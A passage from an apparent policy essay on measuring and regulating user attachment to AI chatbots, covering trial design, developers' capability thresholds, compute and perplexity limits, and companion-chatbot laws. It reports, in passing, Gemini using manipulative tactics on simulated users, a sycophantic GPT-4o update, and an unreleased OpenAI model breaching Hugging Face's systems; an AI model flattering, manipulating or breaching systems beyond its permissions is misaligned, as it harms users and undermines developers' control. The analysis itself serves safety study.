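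Small design choices also changed how the models ranked. The meat test used one simulated person who was easy to persuade and one who was hard, and the model rankings for the two had a correlation of −0.30. In the debate, removing a limit on message length produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.21 with the original.

Attachment tests with simulated users probably have the same weaknesses. A model that appeals to a lonely widower may not appeal to a busy student, so a test should include several kinds of user and report the results for each separately. Developers should also report how often a model declines to act as a companion, and how much attachment it elicits when it agrees. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the model is bad at eliciting attachment or that it often declines the role.

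### Which cheap tests predict what people do?

Automated tests can predict fairly well how readers will perceive a text. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' argument test, the AI judge matched 77% of 211 human verdicts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people saw a model as more human-like when it was prompted to show the behaviours that AnthroBench counts.

Changes in a person are harder to predict with automated tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a review that found a strong match with human results for automated tests that rate arguments, but a mixed match for those that test whether someone's opinions or actions shift. In DeepMind's policy studies, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, so a test with only simulated users would have overstated how often it manipulates. The two AI judges in CoMPASS ranked models almost identically but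 disagreed about whether pressure from users changed the models' behaviour.

None of these tests has been shown to predict attachment after weeks of use. A shorter human trial is the most promising substitute. In Fang and colleagues' study, people's emotional dependence after one week strongly predicted their dependence at the end of the month. That result shows which people will be most dependent, but it doesn't show which model will elicit the most attachment.

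Researchers could find out whether a short test predicts attachment by putting about 15 models through both the test and a month-long trial. With 400 people per model, roughly the group size that Kirk and colleagues used, they would need 6,000 participants, fewer than DeepMind recruited. A correlation of 0.8 across the models would be convincing evidence that the short test works, but one of 0.3 could easily be chance. They should also plot the results, because attachment peaks at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and a test of relationship-seeking could predict attachment well up to that level but fail beyond it.

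### Time, cost and ethics

The speed of model releases is a serious obstacle to these evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026 and published the safety report for its next update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), 15 days later. A four-week trial that began on release day would have been only about half finished by then.

A permanent trial could partly solve this. New volunteers would join every week, and researchers would randomly assign them to the current model or to an older reference model that never changes. Using the same reference throughout would make results from different months comparable. Researchers could run quick automated tests on every update, and a full trial on each new model family and any update that noticeably changes a model's manner.

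Money should be less of a problem for a large developer. If sadness at parting has a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 6-point difference between two models with 80% power takes about 390 people per group. Paying 800 people $15 an hour for four hours each would cost $48,000, plus staff and recruitment. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, which would cost more than $700,000 even at $1 an hour.

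But developers would learn little about rare, intense bonds from a trial of this size. If 0.15% of users form one, a trial of 800 people would include about one such user. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take around 16,000 people per group, so developers would have to look for such cases in live use.

The ethical problems are harder to solve with money. Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they invented the supplements, funds and charities and explained the deception afterwards. Researchers have no comparable way to fake attachment. If a participant comes to depend on a model, that dependence is real, and an explanation at the end may not undo it.

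Researchers can reduce the risk by checking on participants during the trial, letting them leave without losing pay, and offering support when access ends. They could also exclude people who are isolated or in distress, but these people may be the most likely to become attached, so a trial without them could make a model look safer than it is. King describes a similar problem at DeepMind, which is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically when the test involves deeply held personal beliefs.

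Measuring the upper limit of a model's ability to elicit attachment is even riskier, because it means deliberately building a model to make people attached to it. Developers could begin with simulated users and single sessions with well-informed volunteers, and compare several models under the same companion instructions. This would show whether more capable models are better at following those instructions, but not how strong a bond they could create over months.

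## Do thresholds for dangerous capabilities cover attachment and manipulation?

A test of attachment has little effect unless a bad result obliges the developer to act. For dangers such as biological weapons, large developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. Google has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI had one for persuasion until 2025. Neither company has one for attachment. The existing thresholds suit attachment poorly because they are meant to catch dangers that only very capable models pose.

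### How a capability threshold works

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defining the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Google tests each new frontier model before its first external release and sets an alert level that a model should reach before the threshold. A model at the alert level gets a closer assessment and usually more safeguards. Google treats a model below every threshold as an acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities needed to cause those harms.

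Reaching a threshold can delay a company's development work. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of post-training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's rating, the first at that level.

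This approach assumes that a model below the threshold is fairly safe and that more ability means more danger. Both are reasonable assumptions for cyberattacks, since a model that can't find security flaws can't exploit them, but neither works well for attachment. Users kept returning to Chai's companion app, which was built on a 6-billion-parameter model, and Kirk and colleagues varied how much attachment a single Llama model elicited with little change in its abilities.

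An update that made a model much warmer or more flattering, but no better at coding, might also fail to trigger a new assessment at Google or OpenAI. Google decides whether to repeat the full assessment of an updated model partly based on the model's size and its scores on general capability benchmarks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a fine-tuned version of a model that was below the threshold, unless there is reason to think its capability has risen significantly.

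### Persuasion in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It defined four levels of persuasion risk by comparing a model with human persuaders.

| Level | How persuasive the model is |
|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with an ordinary person |
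| High | As persuasive as someone who can change a whole country |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower. A rise in any one category was enough to trigger the rules, because OpenAI recognised that abilities in different areas might improve at different rates.

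OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o, which many people later mourned, as low risk in three categories and narrowly medium in the fourth, persuasion. A medium rating was low enough for release, and it came from tests of whether the model changed people's opinions, which are weak evidence about attachment.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The new version covers only severe harms, meaning those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria and that many of them need society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

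Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework for its clearer risk categories, while others criticized it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for particular people, such as children and those who know little about AI.

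OpenAI's reasons explain why it removed persuasion from the main list, but not why it dropped the category altogether. The 2025 framework also has a list of research categories, for abilities that don't meet all the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to that list but left persuasion out. A model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest would be capable of severe harm. Current models are a long way from that, but this is a weak reason to stop rating them, because they could be given a low rating instead.

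OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o nine days after dropping its persuasion category. The category probably wouldn't have stopped the update, because its tests measured how well a model could persuade people, not how readily it agreed with them.

To comply with European and Californian law, OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

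That argument is sensible for influence operations, which may be visible only in the behaviour of many accounts together. It works less well for attachment. Someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot isn't breaking any rules, so monitoring for misuse wouldn't find them.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again. Its stated plans concern monitoring, alignment and security, and don't include restoring persuasion.

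### Google, Anthropic and the European code

Google added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". This would happen over the course of interactions with the model and could be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps this definition and still calls the level exploratory. DeepMind's studies with participants are an early attempt to measure this kind of ability.

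The definition partly fits companion chatbots, because it covers influence that builds up over many conversations and counts changes in behaviour as well as belief. But Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, which means somebody has to be using the model to cause harm. A chatbot that makes lonely people dependent because raters preferred a friendly tone doesn't fit that category, since nobody has misused it.

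Version 3.1 also added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier might have suited attachment better, but Google created it only for weapons and for risks from AI research and misalignment. Google argues that harm from manipulation would develop slowly and that society could defend itself, so very costly security measures aren't justified.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for persuasion. In version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but left them out because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. Version 3, from February 2026, concentrates on weapons, sabotage and automated AI research.

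The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by requiring companies that sign its safety chapter to assess their most advanced models for harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions long conversations and influence that people can't easily detect, both of which could apply to an AI companion. However, the word "strategic" excludes most attachment, because developers often produce it without trying to change anyone's beliefs.

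Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and a company could choose to assess attachment under that heading. But the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and attachment doesn't fit that definition well, because people grieved for Replika companions that ran on older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### Would attachment meet OpenAI's criteria?

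OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The evidence on attachment suggests the following answers.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does attachment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to severe harm | Possibly, if small harms add up across very many users |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly, since trials can measure attachment but not the point at which it becomes harmful |
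| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Unknown |
| Net new | Something people couldn't bring about with the tools of 2021, without frontier AI | No, since XiaoIce's users were forming bonds by 2018 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that is immediate or has no feasible remedy | Mostly no, since bonds take time to form and developers can change a model |

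Whether the harm from attachment could count as severe depends partly on whether harms to separate people are added together. Suppose a billion people use chatbots each week and 0.15% of them show heightened attachment, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. If one in a thousand of those 1.5 million people were gravely harmed as a result, that would be 1,500 people. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real one, but the example shows how a rare outcome could harm more than a thousand people without anything that looks like a catastrophe.

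Such harm would still fall outside California's law on frontier models. According to OpenAI's compliance framework, the law's threshold is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Attachment clearly fails the "net new" criterion, for a reason closely related to separate scaling. If an old or small model is enough to elicit a strong bond, frontier models didn't create the danger. But a deliberate campaign that used millions of AI companions to sway an election could meet all five criteria.

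### Thresholds based on training computation

Lawmakers want thresholds that officials can check without weeks of testing, and they have mostly chosen training computation. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

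Llama-3.1-70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. The table compares three models from earlier experiments with the lower, European threshold.

| Model | What it did | Estimated operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Ran Chai's companion app | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.14% |
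| Llama-3.1-8B | Matched an older GPT-4o at persuasion, with a reward model's help | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Elicited attachment in the month-long trial | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |

Neither threshold would cover any of the three models. But the Commission can designate models below its threshold, and it may consider how many users they have, so a very popular companion model could still come under the rules.

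Post-training adds very little to a model's training computation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Ibrahim and colleagues made models much warmer by training them on 3,667 rewritten replies. If each example had 1,000 tokens and was used ten times, that would be about 37 million tokens, or one part in 400,000 of Llama's original training.

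Training computation is also becoming a less reliable guide to general capability. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a yardstick closer to capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. For a text of N tokens,

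loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^loss,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower numbers are better.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began solving open mathematical problems. The geometric average of the probability they gave the correct next token therefore rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to an average probability of about 50%.

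Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They wouldn't cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a concrete milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called for limits with safeguards before each step.

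Perplexity would miss almost everything developers can change about a model's manner. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to be helpful and honest, among other things. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same base model and different post-training would therefore have the same perplexity, even if one flattered users and the other didn't. OpenAI also measures perplexity on its own unpublished code, which has little to do with how a model talks to a lonely person.

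The measure also misses a lot of general capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Much of that training would probably go into mathematics and coding, but some could go into making models more appealing, and the limit wouldn't restrict either.

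Comparisons between companies are also difficult. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75.

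Pachocki proposed perplexity as a way to pace frontier research, not to protect users from unhealthy attachments. Perplexity does not measure how a model talks to users, but this is a problem only if people assume that a limit on general capability covers every risk.

### Laws that follow the product

Laws on companion chatbots apply to a product regardless of the size of the model behind it. New York and California were early to pass them, and both laws are now in force.

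| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Which systems it covers | Those that simulate a relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | Those that give human-like replies, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship |
| Reminders that it is an AI | At the start, and at least every three hours | When a reasonable person might be misled, and every three hours for known minors |
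| Suicide and self-harm | Operators need a protocol | Operators need a published protocol and must report annually from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

These laws can apply to a small companion app that no compute threshold would cover. New York's definition may be too narrow because it includes only systems that remember past sessions, and memory did little to increase attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. California's definition is broader and arguably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, although it exempts tools used only for purposes such as customer service.

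The reminders probably do little to prevent attachment. Participants in the month-long trial became attached through conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, far too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. They also knew they were talking to an AI, as did Weizenbaum's secretary. Neither law directly limits warmth, flattery or emotional dependence. An earlier draft of California's law would have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that clause. The remaining provisions are worthwhile, but they mainly protect people against deception and in emergencies.

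China addresses dependence more directly. Its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services told providers not to design services to replace social contact or induce dependence. They also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. But when the final rules took effect in July 2026, users grieved for companions that disappeared. This suggests that a rule meant to reduce attachment can hurt people who are already attached, unless it also covers how a service may end.

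Since February 2025, the AI Act has also prohibited systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. This ban applies regardless of how much computation was used to train the system. It might cover a companion app that makes users feel guilty when they try to leave, if regulators could show that the harm was significant, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a chatbot that is simply good company.

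Laws that regulate companion products don't easily cover attachment that forms outside those products. Many people who mourned GPT-4o had been using a general assistant, and people can run open models as companions on their own computers. In both cases, there may be no companion company to regulate.

### Should catastrophic-risk frameworks include attachment?

One argument for leaving attachment out of these frameworks is that their safeguards don't suit it. Protecting a model's weights from theft, blocking dangerous requests or pausing development wouldn't help someone who relies too heavily on an ordinary chatbot. Restricting frontier models would also achieve little, because a free model from 2024 can elicit attachment. For other misuse risks, Google considers whether public models with weaker safeguards already have the same ability.

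Attachment is also not harmful in itself. The month-long trial found no detectable average effect on emotional health, and some users value these relationships. Biological-weapons thresholds don't involve this trade-off, since nobody benefits from a novice being able to make a pathogen. Adding common, mostly mild problems to a framework meant to prevent mass casualties could also distract the people who run it.

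The best argument for including attachment in these thresholds is that it could give one company influence over very many people at once. Each user's conversations are private, but a single update can change how the model talks to all of them. If a model had a million attached users, whoever controlled its post-training could push them all in the same direction, even without better arguments than anyone else. That resembles the danger OpenAI had in mind in 2023, and it could grow with capability if stronger models are better at sustaining relationships for years.

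Frameworks also have more authority than ordinary product tests. Under OpenAI's framework, a senior safety group reviews the results and a board committee oversees the decisions. When testers had doubts about the April 2025 update, no comparable process required the company to act on them.

On balance, these frameworks should cover the deliberate use of attachment to influence people, but not everyday attachment. Google could cover this use without changing its definition, by testing whether a model that has built a relationship with someone over several weeks can change their beliefs and behaviour more than a stranger can. OpenAI would first have to restore persuasion to its framework, at least as a research category.

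For everyday attachment, a limit on measured effects would work better than a threshold for ability. A developer could promise not to release an update if people became much more attached to it than to a fixed reference model. It would run this comparison after any noticeable change in the model's manner, whether or not benchmark scores had changed. OpenAI accepted part of this idea after withdrawing the sycophantic update, when it said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch.

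Choosing the limit would be difficult. If it were set at the 6-point rise in sadness from the month-long trial, it would be hard to argue that it prevented enough harm to justify it. A higher limit might miss the few people who form the most intense bonds.
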